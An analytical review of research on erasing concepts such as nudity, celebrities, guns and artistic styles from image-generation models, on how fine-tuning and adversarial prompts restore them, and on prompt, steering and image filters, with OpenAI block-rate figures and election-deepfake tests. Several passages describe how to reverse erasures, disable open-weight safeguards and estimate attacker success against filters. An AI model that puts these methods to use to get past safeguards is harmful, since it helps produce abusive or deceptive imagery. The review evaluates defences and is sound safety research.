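Receler, the method in the last row, adds small modules to the denoiser and trains them against adversarial prompts. It did well on golf balls, which appeared in only 4% of images at the end. The classifier found nudity in 61% of images, but Receler has no revival point for nudity because the CLIP score stayed slightly too low. The missing revival point does not make Receler robust on nudity, and the recognition rate is the more useful column for judging safety.

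These results confirm that harmless training can restore concepts, but they are weaker evidence about the effect of distance. Each new subject adds more training, so a concept that returns at the fifth stage may have returned because of the accumulated training rather than that particular subject. The supplement to *The Illusion of Unlearning* also describes the order of the subjects inconsistently, in one place as increasing distance and in another as increasing similarity.

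George and colleagues offer a tentative explanation for methods that map the erased concept to a substitute. Aladawi, Alam and Karray (2026), in *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, restate their reasoning in terms of gradients. Let g_new be the gradient of the error on the fine-tuning images and g_old the gradient of the error on pictures of the erased concept. A small training step of size η changes the second error by about

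−η · (g_new · g_old)

If the dot product of the gradients is positive, a training step that improves the new pictures also improves pictures of the erased concept. With g_new = (1, 0.2), g_old = (0.1, 1) and η = 0.1, the error on the erased concept falls by 0.03. Aladawi and colleagues call this error the unlearning loss and say that it rises, but a positive product would make it fall. This is the same overlap idea as before, but it doesn't assume a linear model.

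Aladawi and colleagues also repeated the experiment on the same model. With ESD-u, golf balls returned almost at once, while Van Gogh's style took much longer. They suggest that an object is stored compactly and a style is spread across many layers, so more of the network has to change before the style returns. The earlier results do not show this pattern. With ESD-u, golf balls returned after four subjects and Van Gogh's style after five, and with SalUn, Van Gogh's style returned first.

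Which weights an erasure method edits may matter more. In the repeat, Van Gogh's style never returned after ESD-x, which edits only the cross-attention layers, but did return after ESD-u, which edits the rest of the denoiser. Aladawi and colleagues point out that fine-tuning updates many of the weights ESD-u had changed.

### Other kinds of fine-tuning and newer models

Resurgence is often weaker when someone teaches a model a single new subject. In *Erased but Recoverable*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) erased guns from a Stable Diffusion model and then personalised it with pictures of a dog. When guns had been erased with ESD, the success rate of ordinary prompts for guns rose from 2% to between 6% and 24%, depending on the fine-tuning technique. With UCE, it rose from 8% to between 10% and 14%.

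The same training could weaken the model's resistance to adversarial prompts much more. Against a model unlearned with ESD, one automated prompt attack succeeded 20% of the time before personalisation and between 46% and 60% afterwards. A second attack's success rate fell from 47% to between 24% and 32%. A developer who tests only ordinary prompts after fine-tuning could still miss most of the damage.

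A model that resists adversarial prompts before fine-tuning may not resist them afterwards. *SPQR* (Alam, Saadi and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark that scores safety before and after harmless fine-tuning, mainly on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Its examples of models that became unsafe include versions edited with AdvUnlearn and STEREO, which both use adversarial training. For most of the stronger methods, LoRA fine-tuning did less harm than retraining all the weights.

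The benchmark also improves on earlier measurements of unsafe content. Alam and colleagues rejected Q16, the classifier used in *Unstable Unlearning*, because of evidence that it is unreliable. They checked their replacement against human labels on 250 images, and it wrongly flagged 10% of the safe images and missed 11% of the unsafe ones. The large increases in the earlier unsafe-content results are probably real, but the exact percentages are less trustworthy than those for celebrities.

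Alam and colleagues report the same kinds of failure on SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX. Two smaller experiments also point to a problem in FLUX. In *How Robust is Model Editing after Fine-Tuning?* (2025), reviewers rated 43 images as safe after a safety edit, but 12 of them moved to another category after fine-tuning, though not all 12 were necessarily unsafe. *Safety Alignment Backfires* (2024) reports that FLUX.1 added signatures to 3% of its pictures before fine-tuning and 25% afterwards, even though the new training images contained no signatures or other text. No researcher had erased signatures from the model, so the developers' own training seems to have suppressed them.

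### Bringing a concept back on purpose

Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Erased or Dormant?*, tried to restore concepts that ESD and UCE had erased from Stable Diffusion 1.4. One attack reverses ESD's training objective, and the other personalises the model with pictures of the erased concept. They tested ten kinds of object and judged the results with an image classifier.

| Model | Objects recognised |
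|---|---|
| Original | 74.9% |
| After ESD | 0.5% |
| After ESD and reversed training | 76.7% |
| After ESD and personalisation | 47.0% |
| After UCE | 11.2% |
| After UCE and reversed training | 48.8% |
| After UCE and personalisation | 58.3% |

Restoring a concept took about four minutes with personalisation and six with reversed training, on a single consumer graphics card. Liu and Zhang timed this only for cassette players, which even the original model drew recognisably in just 6.8% of images, so the times may differ for other objects. Still, undoing the erasure clearly took far less computing time than training a model.

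UCE, which had withstood harmless fine-tuning well, failed against both attacks. Results also differed widely between implementations of the same method, which the averages don't show. After UCE had supposedly erased golf balls, Liu and Zhang's classifier still recognised them in 68.5% of images. The corresponding figure was 1% for George and colleagues and 80% for Aladawi and colleagues. Researchers need to check that an erasure worked before they can say that fine-tuning undid it.

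### Did the model remember or learn again?

Liu and Zhang conclude that ESD and UCE suppress concepts without eliminating them. Other evidence supports this, but their personalisation test cannot establish it, because the test supplies pictures of the concept. A model can learn the concept from those pictures even if it retained nothing of it, as Creţu and colleagues showed with the Pokémon character Sprigatito.

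Liu and Zhang's results for artistic styles also suggest new learning. The original model's pictures had an average similarity of 0.226 to a description of Caravaggio's style, but after ESD and personalisation the score was 0.971. A model that had only recovered its old ability should have returned to about 0.226, so the higher score must reflect the supplied paintings or a problem with the measurement.

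Reversed training needs no pictures of the concept, but the paper's notation suggests that its training target comes from the original model. If so, the original model supplies the missing content in another form, and the lack of pictures may not make this a cleaner test.

To tell whether an erased model retained the concept or learned it again from the new images, researchers would need to compare it with a model that never saw the concept and was fine-tuned in the same way. If both acquired the concept at the same rate, the new images would be enough to explain the result. Neither *Unstable Unlearning* nor Liu and Zhang includes such a model, and the published results of George and colleagues compare the edited models only with the original Stable Diffusion 1.4.

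For celebrities, harmless fine-tuning provides strong evidence that unlearning left information in the weights, even without this control. A model cannot learn an actor's face, or the name that goes with it, from portraits of ten other people. So when recognition of 100 erased celebrities rises from 14% to 95%, nearly all of the returning detail must already have been there.

The argument is weaker for unsafe content. Harmless fine-tuning also raised the unsafe output of the model that Friedrich and colleagues had trained on filtered data. That model had little or no direct memory of unsafe images to recover, so it was probably combining harmless elements more freely. Some of the increase that *Unstable Unlearning* measured for violence and hate could have the same cause.

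Researchers have run the full control on image classifiers, which take much less compute to train than image generators. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) made classifiers unlearn particular training examples and then fine-tuned them only on the remaining data. Accuracy on the forgotten examples rose from about 50% to nearly 100%. As a control, they retrained a classifier from scratch without those examples and gave it the same fine-tuning. Its accuracy on them stayed at about 50%, so the knowledge recovered by the first classifiers must have survived the unlearning.

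In *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026) found that unlearned models keep much of their internal representation of the forgotten data, even when their outputs suggest they have forgotten it. Siddiqui and colleagues found that unlearned classifiers resisted relearning better when their weights had moved further from the original ones. These results may not hold for image generators, for which nobody has yet run an equally clean comparison.

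## Can a model be made to resist harmful fine-tuning?

*Unstable Unlearning* showed that fine-tuning can bring back an erased concept by accident. An attacker can also do this deliberately by training the model on pictures of the concept. To prevent this, some researchers prepare a model before release so that harmful fine-tuning fails or takes much more training. People should still be able to teach the prepared model a new pet, product or drawing style.

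Making a model resist harmful fine-tuning is harder than removing a concept from it. Stable Diffusion 1.4 learned to draw the Pokémon character Sprigatito through fine-tuning, even though the character was not in its original training data. A resistant model must therefore learn a forbidden concept more slowly than a model that was never trained on it. Harmful and harmless fine-tuning are also the same operation on different pictures, so the defence has to respond to what the pictures show.

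### Making relearning damage the model

Gao, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-Unlearning on Diffusion Models*, rehearse the attack while they erase the concept. Their training objective has two parts. The first is an ordinary erasure objective, such as ESD's. For the second, the program takes a copy of the model, fine-tunes it briefly on images F of the erased concept, and measures what happened. If θ is the released weights and θ_FT the fine-tuned copy, it minimises

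−L(θ_FT; F) − ζ · [L(θ_FT; R) − L(θ; R)]

Here L is the usual denoising error, R is a set of harmless images and ζ is a fixed weight. The value is low when the copy is still bad at the erased concept and has become worse at harmless images. If an attacker trains the model on nudity, it should then lose the ability to draw related things, such as people.

For a single simulated step of size τ, the second part is approximately

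−L(θ; F) + τ‖g_F‖² + τζ (g_F · g_R)

where g_F and g_R are the gradients of the error on the two sets of images. Suppose g_F = (1, 0), g_R = (−0.5, 1) and the attacker's step size is 0.1. One step lowers the error on the erased concept by 0.1 and raises the error on harmless images by 0.05. If the defence also shrinks g_F to (0.5, 0), the same step lowers the first error by only 0.025. The defence therefore slows relearning and makes it destructive, but both effects describe the model's immediate surroundings. The formula does not cover what happens after many steps.

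Gao and colleagues tested six erased versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4, with and without the defence, by training them on varied images of nudity. The table gives the average share of generated images that showed nudity.

| Training steps | Erasure only | With meta-unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6% | 0.9% |
| 50 | 27.3% | 11.0% |
| 100 | 39.7% | 23.7% |
| 200 | 41.7% | 29.5% |
| 300 | 39.6% | 28.9% |

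Meta-unlearning slowed relearning but did not stop it. The defended models needed about 200 steps to reach the level that undefended models reached in 50. After 300 steps, an attacker would need about nine attempts for a 95% chance of success against a defended model and six against an undefended one.

The damage to related abilities also faded. After one step of harmful training, a defended model asked to draw a woman produced an image with no human features. Over the next eleven steps the figure came back, though in poor quality. Simulating five steps of the attack instead of one did not help either, as nudity after the real attack rose from 26.8% to 32.4%.

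The results for harmless fine-tuning were better. After 300 steps on pictures of subjects such as pets and furniture, nudity appeared in 14.8% of images with erasure alone and 5.0% with meta-unlearning. For the larger SDXL model, Gao and colleagues give no percentages, but they show sample pictures in which nudity, two cartoon characters and two painters' styles did not return after 100 steps of training on them.

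### Immunising a model against one concept

*IMMA* (2023), an earlier method that also simulates an attack, looks for weights that make a poor starting point for learning a forbidden concept. The paper reports that the model stays usable for other concepts. However, *GIFT* (Abdalla, Shaheen and colleagues, 2025) tested IMMA on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and found that it blocked relearning but made the model much worse at drawing and learning harmless subjects.

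GIFT, their own method, drops the simulated attack. It alternates between ordinary training on safe images and an immunisation step that minimises

−‖ε − ε_θ(x, c, t)‖² + β Σ_j ‖z_j − n_j‖²

for images x of the forbidden concept and their captions c. The first term is gradient ascent. In the second, z_j is the activity of the network's layer j and n_j is random noise with the same mean and variance, so training scrambles what the layers compute for such images.

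The second term is there because a model can give bad output while its inner layers still encode the concept, and fine-tuning then only has to reconnect those layers to the output. In information theory terms, the layers always hold at least as much information about the input as the output does, so scrambling them limits the information in both.

GIFT reportedly resisted 2,500 steps of harmful fine-tuning on sexual content, but the only evidence is sample pictures from 500, 1,000 and 2,500 steps, in which the defended model produced noise or failed images. Abdalla and colleagues give no success rate for this test, so it's unclear how often the model failed to resist.

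For artistic styles, the protection reaches its limit well before that point. GIFT completely blocked Van Gogh's style until about step 600. After that, the model began to produce near-copies of the training paintings, even when the prompt asked for a cat. It had memorised the pictures without learning to apply the style to new subjects. This is an obstacle for someone who wants new images, but it also means the weights were absorbing the forbidden material.

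GIFT preserved a model's ability to learn harmless concepts much better than IMMA did. Across 26 versions, each immunised against a different object, models fine-tuned on safe objects scored close to an undefended model. Abdalla and colleagues immunised each model against only one concept, and they acknowledge that a model may perform worse on harmless subjects that look like the forbidden one. They also say that GIFT does not guarantee full immunity.

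### Placing the edit where later training is less likely to reach

Aladawi and colleagues start from a model that another method has already erased. Their projected gradient unlearning continues the erasure for a short time but restricts which directions in the weights it may use. The program first records each layer's inputs while the model draws concepts that look like the erased one. It finds the main directions of those inputs, builds a matrix P that projects onto them, and removes that part from every erasing update g:

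g ← g − gP

Suppose a layer has two inputs and the similar concepts use only the first. An erasing update of (0.4, 0.3) becomes (0, 0.3). Later fine-tuning on pictures that also use only the first input changes only the first weight, so the edit stays intact. Fine-tuning on pictures that use both inputs can still overwrite the edit.

The projection constrains the developer's updates but not the user's, so it does not guarantee that later fine-tuning cannot undo the erasure, although Aladawi and colleagues write that it does. Fine-tuning on images of the erased concept is especially likely to change the model along the directions where the edit was made. Their experiments did not test this case, since they fine-tuned only on harmless images.

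On Stable Diffusion 1.4 with ESD-u, the method reduced the highest recognition rate for Van Gogh's style from 71.4% to 28.6%, and for golf balls from 75.0% to 40.0%. Meta-unlearning reached 35.2% and 22.5% in the same tests. The researchers call the first result complete protection because it is below their 30% threshold, but the style still returned in more than a quarter of images. Among the similar concepts used, ping-pong balls, pearls and eggs protected against the return of golf balls better than other sports balls did, which suggests that shape and texture matter more than category.

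The method's main advantage is that it needs less time and memory than meta-unlearning. It takes about 6 minutes and 12 GB of graphics memory, while meta-unlearning takes about two hours and more than 40 GB. The 6 minutes do not include the original erasure or the search for a good setting. Van Gogh's style still returned with two of the four settings tried.

SHACE, a newer method from Li and colleagues, also tries to keep the edit away from parts of the model that later training would restore. The group had earlier restored a model's erased ability to generate guns by teaching it to generate a particular dog. They found that some attention heads, the parallel units inside an attention layer, change little during fine-tuning, and that in an erased model these heads drift back towards their original behaviour. SHACE therefore freezes 30 of these heads during erasure and makes the edit elsewhere.

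After fine-tuning on dogs, guns appeared in 34% of images when no heads were frozen and 6% with SHACE. But they appeared in only 4% when 30 random heads, or the 30 least stable ones, were frozen instead. Those two versions were weaker against adversarial prompts, at 42% and 38% compared with 16% for SHACE, but they had also been weaker before fine-tuning. Freezing some heads clearly helped, but the evidence that stability is the reason is weak.

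### Memorising something else instead

Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Irreversible Machine Unlearning for Diffusion Models* that many erasures are easy to reverse because their training never converges. Gradient ascent can always increase the error further, and SalUn's target keeps changing because it comes from the model being trained. In their account, the weights end up at an unstable point close to where they started, and further training lets them return.

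Their method, DiMUM, gives the model a definite new answer to learn. It pairs captions for the forbidden concept with pictures of something else and trains on them in the normal way:

L = β‖ε − ε_θ(x′_t, c_u)‖² + ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, c)‖²

The caption c_u specifies Van Gogh's style, but x′_t is a noisy picture in another style. The second term is the ordinary training loss on the images to keep. Once both errors stop falling, more training on those images changes the model little.

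The researchers used a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 fine-tuned for UnlearnCanvas. After making it unlearn Van Gogh's style, they attacked it by training it for 10,000 steps on pictures in other styles. They report the highest recognition rate at any point in the attack, which is stricter than measuring only at the end. With 2,000 steps of unlearning before the attack, Van Gogh's style returned in up to 98% of images for ESD, 39% for SalUn and 2% for DiMUM. About 400 attack steps were enough to reverse ESD.

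DiMUM needed a fairly long unlearning run to achieve this. With 1,000 unlearning steps, the style returned in up to 17% of images. In small models trained on CIFAR-10 and given 10,000 unlearning steps, 60,000 attack steps restored an erased class in 26% to 72% of images. With 20,000 unlearning steps, the same attack restored it in 3% to 25%.

The experiments do not fully support the word "irreversible" in the title, because the attack images never showed the erased concept. The argument about settled weights also applies only to images without that concept. If an attacker trains the model on real Van Gogh paintings captioned with the painter's name, the model's error on them is large, so training has much to correct.

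### Why a claim needs a budget

A fine-tuning budget is the amount of training a defence has to withstand. *Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning* (Mansi, Kori and colleagues, 2026) shows why it matters. The paper's method, TRUST, updates only the weights that most affect how well a picture matches the forbidden prompt. It chooses these weights again after every step, unlike SalUn, which chooses them once.

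One study erased nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.5, then trained the model on images of nudity for 30 steps. The share of unsafe images rose from 0.27% to 0.38%, which the study calls a negligible recovery under its "bounded" protocol. That is accurate for 30 steps, but the study does not report how the same training affected a model whose nudity had been erased by another method. The attack may therefore have been too weak to restore nudity in any model.

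A defended model can look nearly immune to harmful fine-tuning if the test stops too early. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, one defended model produced nudity in 2% of images after 50 steps of fine-tuning, 26% after 100 and 38% after 200.

The next table compares the defences. "Harmless adaptation" means the researchers checked whether the model could still learn or draw harmless things after further training.

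| Defence | Base model | Concept | Largest fine-tuning budget | Result | Harmless adaptation tested? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-unlearning | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Nudity | 300 steps on the concept | Nudity in 13% to 49% of images, against 23% to 56% without the defence | Safety measured |
| Meta-unlearning | SDXL | Nudity, characters, styles | 100 steps on the concept | No return in sample pictures | Sample pictures |
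| GIFT | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Sexual content | 2,500 steps on the concept | Noise or failed images in sample pictures | Yes |
| Projected gradient unlearning | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Van Gogh, golf balls | 500 harmless images | Recognised in up to 28.6% and 40.0% | Erasure measured, not learning |
| SHACE | Stable Diffusion 1.4, 1.5 and 2.0 | Guns, nudity, Van Gogh | 600 steps on harmless images | Guns in 2% to 6% of images in the main tests | Yes |
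| DiMUM | Stable Diffusion 1.5, fine-tuned | Van Gogh | 10,000 steps on other styles | Recognised in up to 2% after 2,000 unlearning steps | Erasure measured, not learning |
| TRUST | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Nudity | 30 steps on the concept | Unsafe images rose from 0.27% to 0.38% | Drawing measured, not learning |

DiMUM's 10,000 steps do not show that it is stronger than GIFT, which was tested against fine-tuning on pictures of the forbidden concept. Step counts are also hard to compare because a step can use one image or hundreds, and computing time on a named graphics card would be easier. None of the defences in the table has results on Stable Diffusion 3 or FLUX.

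### Longer attacks, other attacks and outside tests

An attacker who meets resistance can keep training, and the meta-unlearning and GIFT results both show protection weakening as training continues. The attacker can also switch to a different fine-tuning method. IMMA needs a separate immunisation for each method, but GIFT does not, and Abdalla and colleagues show sample pictures in which GIFT also blocked LoRA.

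*ResAlign*, a defence described in *Towards Resilient Safety-driven Unlearning for Diffusion Models against Downstream Fine-tuning* (2025), tries to make unlearning withstand later fine-tuning by simulating many fine-tuning set-ups during the unlearning process. When Li and colleagues tested it on a model with guns erased, ordinary prompts produced a gun in 4% of images before fine-tuning and in 4% to 14% afterwards, depending on the fine-tuning technique. One adversarial prompt attack succeeded 36% of the time before fine-tuning and 56% after the model was fine-tuned to depict a particular dog. In these tests, ResAlign gave useful protection against ordinary prompts but much weaker protection against adversarial ones.

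Outside tests like this one are valuable because designers who test their own defence choose the attack, the concept and the stopping point. *Patronus* (2025), for example, reports that its defended model stayed free of unsafe content throughout fine-tuning on 200 unsafe images. IMMA's designers also reported good results, but the damage to harmless subjects became clear when another group tried it. But most of the outside testers here were promoting their own methods, which gave them a reason to run a rival's defence without much tuning.

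Li and colleagues concede that SHACE, like other methods that edit the weights, gives no general guarantee once someone trains directly on the erased concept. No published result contradicts this. The longest such test in the table runs for 2,500 steps, and an attacker can easily train for longer.

### Is a higher cost enough?

A safeguard that can be broken may still deter some people by making the attack more work, depending on how much work it adds. Creţu and colleagues needed 16 minutes to fine-tune a filtered model with LoRA. If a defence made that take four times as long, roughly the delay that meta-unlearning achieved early in its tests, the attack would take about an hour. That might put off a casual user, but not someone who plans to share the result.

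The reply is stronger for people who mean no harm. Someone teaching a model to draw their dog won't train for longer just to bring back nudity, so meta-unlearning's reduction from 14.8% to 5.0% after harmless fine-tuning is a lasting benefit to them. The reply is also stronger for hosted fine-tuning services, because a host can limit the number of steps. A defence that holds for a few hundred steps could be enough there, provided the host tests it at that limit.

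## How well do safeguards that run at generation time hold?

Fine-tuning cannot undo a prompt filter or an image classifier, because neither is part of the model's weights. But anyone who runs an open-weight model can switch them off, so the best evidence of how well they hold comes from hosted products.

### Checking and rewriting the prompt

The simplest prompt filter is a list of banned words. It is fast, but it misses synonyms and blocks harmless uses of the listed words. A more flexible filter turns the prompt into an embedding and measures how close it is to the embeddings of forbidden concepts. But a request for a leaflet about breast examinations may be close to a sexual concept only because the two share vocabulary.

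*Disciplined Diffusion* (2026) therefore compares each prompt with whole sets of harmful and harmless concepts. It keeps CLIP's text encoder frozen and adds a small network g_θ that maps the encoder's embedding h to a new embedding, z = g_θ(h), in a space designed to separate safe prompts from unsafe ones. Suppose the leaflet prompt has a similarity of 0.7 to the nearest sexual concept and an average similarity of 0.8 to a set of medical prompts. A filter that blocks any prompt with a similarity above 0.6 to a sexual concept would refuse it, but a filter that also considers the medical similarity could let it through. Developers can add the network to an existing system with little extra compute because they don't have to retrain CLIP.

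Some hosts now use a language model to screen requests. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026), a language model checks each request against the company's policies before the image model receives it. The system also analyses uploaded pictures together with the prompt. This matters for editing, where a holiday photograph and a short instruction may each look harmless but together form an abusive request.

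A system can also rewrite a request instead of refusing it. In the "thinking" mode of OpenAI's previous image product, a reasoning model plans the picture first, and OpenAI trained it to turn adversarial requests into safe ones. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) reports that, before any filtering, 6.7% of the images made from adversarial prompts in this mode broke the rules, compared with 22.0% in the ordinary "instant" mode. Rewriting probably also hampers automated prompt searches, because they depend on the image model receiving the user's exact wording. But the reasoning model still has to detect that something is wrong with the request.

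None of these checks can reliably catch a harmless prompt that happens to produce an unsafe picture. Catching one requires a safeguard that acts on the picture itself, during or after generation.

### Steering during denoising

*Safe Latent Diffusion* (2022) introduced the best-known steering method, along with the I2P benchmark. It adds a term to the guidance formula:

ε̃ = ε(z, ∅) + s · [ε(z, c) − ε(z, ∅) − μ · (ε(z, u) − ε(z, ∅))]

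As before, c is the user's prompt, ∅ is the empty prompt and s is the guidance scale. The text u describes unwanted content, such as nudity and violence, and μ sets how strongly the method steers away from it. At each step the denoiser makes three predictions instead of two, one each for the user's prompt, the empty prompt and the unwanted content. The program then subtracts part of the direction towards the unwanted content from the direction towards the prompt.

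Suppose the denoiser predicts, at some point in the latent, 0.3 for the empty prompt, 0.5 for the user's prompt and 0.6 for the unwanted content. With s = 5, ordinary guidance gives 0.3 + 5 × 0.2 = 1.3. With μ = 0.5, the corrected formula gives 0.3 + 5 × (0.2 − 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.55, so the picture moves much less in the direction the prompt shares with the unwanted content. With μ = 1, the result is −0.2, and the picture moves in the opposite direction.

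The method sets the steering strength, μ, separately for each number in the latent, and sets it to zero wherever the prompt is not moving the image towards the unwanted content. A request for a landscape should therefore come out almost unchanged. The program can also wait several steps before steering, so that the layout still follows the prompt and only later details change. The extra prediction increases the denoiser's computation by about half.

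*Safe Latent Diffusion* lets a developer change the list of unwanted content at any time by editing a line of text, whereas ESD trains a similar reversal into the weights. *Safe Latent Diffusion* covers only what that text describes, and it depends on how well the model has learned those concepts. If the developer has filtered nudity out of the training data, the model may predict it poorly, which makes the direction to steer away from less accurate.

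### Checking the finished image

Stable Diffusion 1.4 came with an image classifier called the safety checker. *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* (2022) works out from the public code how it operates, since the filter had no documentation. CLIP's image encoder turns the finished picture into an embedding v. The program then computes the cosine similarity between v and each of 17 fixed vectors k₁ to k₁₇, which represent sensitive concepts, and withholds the picture if

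cos(v, k_i) > τ_i for any i from 1 to 17

where τ_i is the threshold for that concept. A separate comparison with three "special care" concepts comes first. If the picture matches one of those, the checker lowers the other thresholds slightly, so a borderline picture becomes more likely to fail.

The 17 vectors are embeddings of short texts, but the code contains only the vectors, not the texts. A company that built a product on Stable Diffusion therefore could not simply read what the checker was meant to block. Anyone trying to evade the checker could test it privately as often as they liked. Because the list is fixed, the checker also does not flag harmful images unrelated to its 17 concepts.

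OpenAI's image products use a reasoning model that checks the picture against written policies. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI* describes an internal tool of this kind, Safety Reasoner, which lets the company change its policies faster than it could retrain a classifier. However, reasoning takes more time and computing power than comparing an embedding with 17 vectors.

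### What a host can do that a downloaded copy cannot

Removing these safeguards from an open-weight model takes very little skill. A user can delete the safety checker from the program that runs the model and turn off the steering by setting μ to zero. A company that offers the same model through its own website can still enforce both safeguards there.

If someone discovers a way past a host's filters, the host can update them for every user at once. It can also watch for patterns over time. OpenAI compares uploaded files with hashes of known child sexual abuse material, uses a classifier made by Thorn to find new material, and reports what it finds. According to both system cards, the company also suspends some accounts for continuing misuse, in this case requests related to biological weapons.

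These powers make it harder for an attacker to keep trying. Suppose a host closes an account after ten blocked requests. If each attempt succeeds 10% of the time, the attacker has a 65% chance of getting at least one forbidden picture before losing the account. At a 1% success rate, the chance is just under 10%. This assumes the host can link the attempts to one person, which is harder when accounts are free and easy to open.

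### Two filters can share the same blind spots

Most hosts check both the prompt and the generated image, but the second check adds less if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose each check misses 10% of harmful attempts. If their errors are independent, both miss 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of attempts, and an attacker needs 299 attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success. If their errors coincide, the second check catches nothing the first missed, so 10% of attempts get through and the attacker needs only 29.

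Real filters usually fall in between. If the second filter misses 40% of the attempts that the first missed, then 0.1 × 0.4 = 4% get through and an attacker needs 74 attempts. A useful test therefore measures how often each filter catches what the other misses, which can't be worked out from their overall scores.

Two filters are more likely to make the same errors when they have something in common. If both are built on CLIP embeddings, they will probably misjudge some of the same unusual pictures, and if both follow the same written policy, they will pass anything the policy fails to mention. Attackers look for these shared weaknesses. Once someone finds a request that passes both filters, they can repeat it, vary it and tell other people, so the average pass rate on a test set understates their chance of success.

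### OpenAI's published block rates

The *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (April 2026) has enough detail to show how much two real filters overlap. OpenAI generated images from prompts designed to break its rules, had an automated grader judge each image ten times, and checked which of the rule-breaking images each filter would have stopped. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the published counts.

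| | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Images that broke the rules | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Of these, prompt check caught | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Of these, image check caught | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Of these, both checks missed | 3.9% | 12.5% |
| Expected misses if errors were independent | 2.9% | 12.0% |
| Missed images as a share of all images | 0.9% | 0.8% |

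The prompt check and the image check made nearly independent errors. In instant mode, the prompt check missed 31% of the images that the image check missed, only moderately more than the 23% it missed overall. In thinking mode, the two figures were 54% and 52%. A second check was worth having, because the image check alone would have missed 12.7% of the rule-breaking images in instant mode and 23.1% in thinking mode.

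The two modes also show why a block rate alone can mislead. The filters missed three times as large a share of rule-breaking images in thinking mode as in the other mode, yet users would have received such images about equally often in both. Rewriting had already made many requests harmless in thinking mode, and the rule-breaking images that remained may have been harder to recognise.

If every adversarial prompt had the same 0.9% chance of success, an attacker would need about 340 attempts. This is a rough estimate because prompts differ in how often they succeed. OpenAI also reused a set of prompts, whereas a real attacker would revise each request after the last one failed. The grader is also an AI model, and if it tends to miss the same things as the filters, some forbidden images were not counted.

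OpenAI again used adversarial prompts to test two versions of Images 2.5, Sunburst and Flare. Sunburst showed the user an unsafe image for 1.09% of prompts and Flare for 1.41%, compared with 1.64% for Images 2.0. None of these differences was statistically significant. The 1.64% for Images 2.0 is about twice the rate in that product's own system card, so figures from different cards do not form a reliable trend.

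The results by category show where the filters do most of the work. These are the figures for Sunburst.

| Category | Safe image | Blocked | Unsafe image shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% |
| Self-harm | 76.6% | 22.3% | 1.13% |
| Violence and gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% |
| Extremism | 84.6% | 15.4% | 0.00% |
| Wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% |
| Political | 90.4% | 9.2% | 0.35% |

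Political prompts usually produced harmless pictures that needed no blocking. The filters blocked nearly nine in ten sexual prompts. Some of these were blocked before the model had generated an image, so not all of them would have produced a forbidden picture. Even so, if the filters stopped working, users would probably notice the change most in sexual content.

Several of these percentages rest on very few images. The percentages for sexual content are consistent with a set of 193 prompts, which would mean one unsafe image got through, compared with four from Images 2.0. The percentages for extremism are consistent with a set of only 39 prompts, and with no failures in 39, the true failure rate could still be about 7%.

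Neither card reports how often the filters block harmless requests, which is the main drawback of making them stricter. Both kinds of error matter because the service is so large. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (4 November 2026) puts the company's output at 4 billion images a week. If one in a million broke the rules and got through, 4,000 would do so each week. If the filters wrongly stopped one harmless request in a thousand, they would refuse about 4 million a week. Images 2.6 has since succeeded both tested versions, and OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a system card for it.

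### Missed by the filter or allowed by the rules?

OpenAI's tests count an image as a failure only if it breaks OpenAI's own rules. Harmful images can also reach users because the developer chose to permit them or never wrote a rule against them. A more accurate classifier would stop images that break the rules, but not harmful images that the rules allow.

In spring 2026, the Brennan Center for Justice, an American law and policy institute, asked six image generators for fake election material. All six produced some, including realistic pictures of ballot fraud and a false government memo. The centre repeated the test shortly before the midterm elections in November. Ahmed and Doyle (2026) report in *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever* that only one company, OpenAI, had made real safety improvements. Two products had made convincing fakes easier to create and the rest had changed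 little, according to EconoTimes' *Brennan Center Finds Only One Company Improved Election Safeguards* (2026).

*LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes what had changed at OpenAI. In the first round, ChatGPT's slower mode made a fake Homeland Security memo only with a label marking it as fictional and refused to remove the label, while the faster mode removed it on request. The company evidently had a rule but enforced it unevenly. By October, the faster mode drew a cartoon of the memo and the slower one refused altogether. ChatGPT also responded to the other election fraud prompts with cartoons, whereas it had sometimes produced realistic fakes before.

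Google's Gemini, by contrast, had begun producing more realistic images without a visible watermark, though an invisible one remained. This looks like a product decision rather than a filter failure. An invisible watermark helps people who see the image later only if they have a tool that can read it. Most of the chatbots in the Brennan Center's study could not recognise AI-generated images, even ones they had made themselves.

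Meta AI refused in April to make a fake executive order on postal voting, but in October the same request produced one, with some garbled text. Meta may have relaxed a rule or weakened a filter, but the same system can also answer the same prompt differently, and one request is too few to tell. Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, replied to the testers that election disinformation "isn't listed in disallowed activities". If that is accurate, xAI's rules permitted Grok's fakes and no classifier had failed. But chatbots often describe their own rules wrongly, so xAI's published policy would be better evidence.

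Some refusals were only partial. Runway's generator drew a requested scene of ballot tampering but left out the incriminating detail, which Gemini then added. Each host can control only its own service, so the picture a determined user gets may depend on the most permissive product they can reach.

OpenAI's improvement also seems to have been narrower than the Brennan Center's result might suggest. Less than a week later, NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources, reported in *Le nouveau générateur d’images d’OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* (2026) that OpenAI's new image generator illustrated false claims about midterm candidates in 80% of cases. Both results could be right, because the Brennan Center had concentrated on fraud and the voting process.

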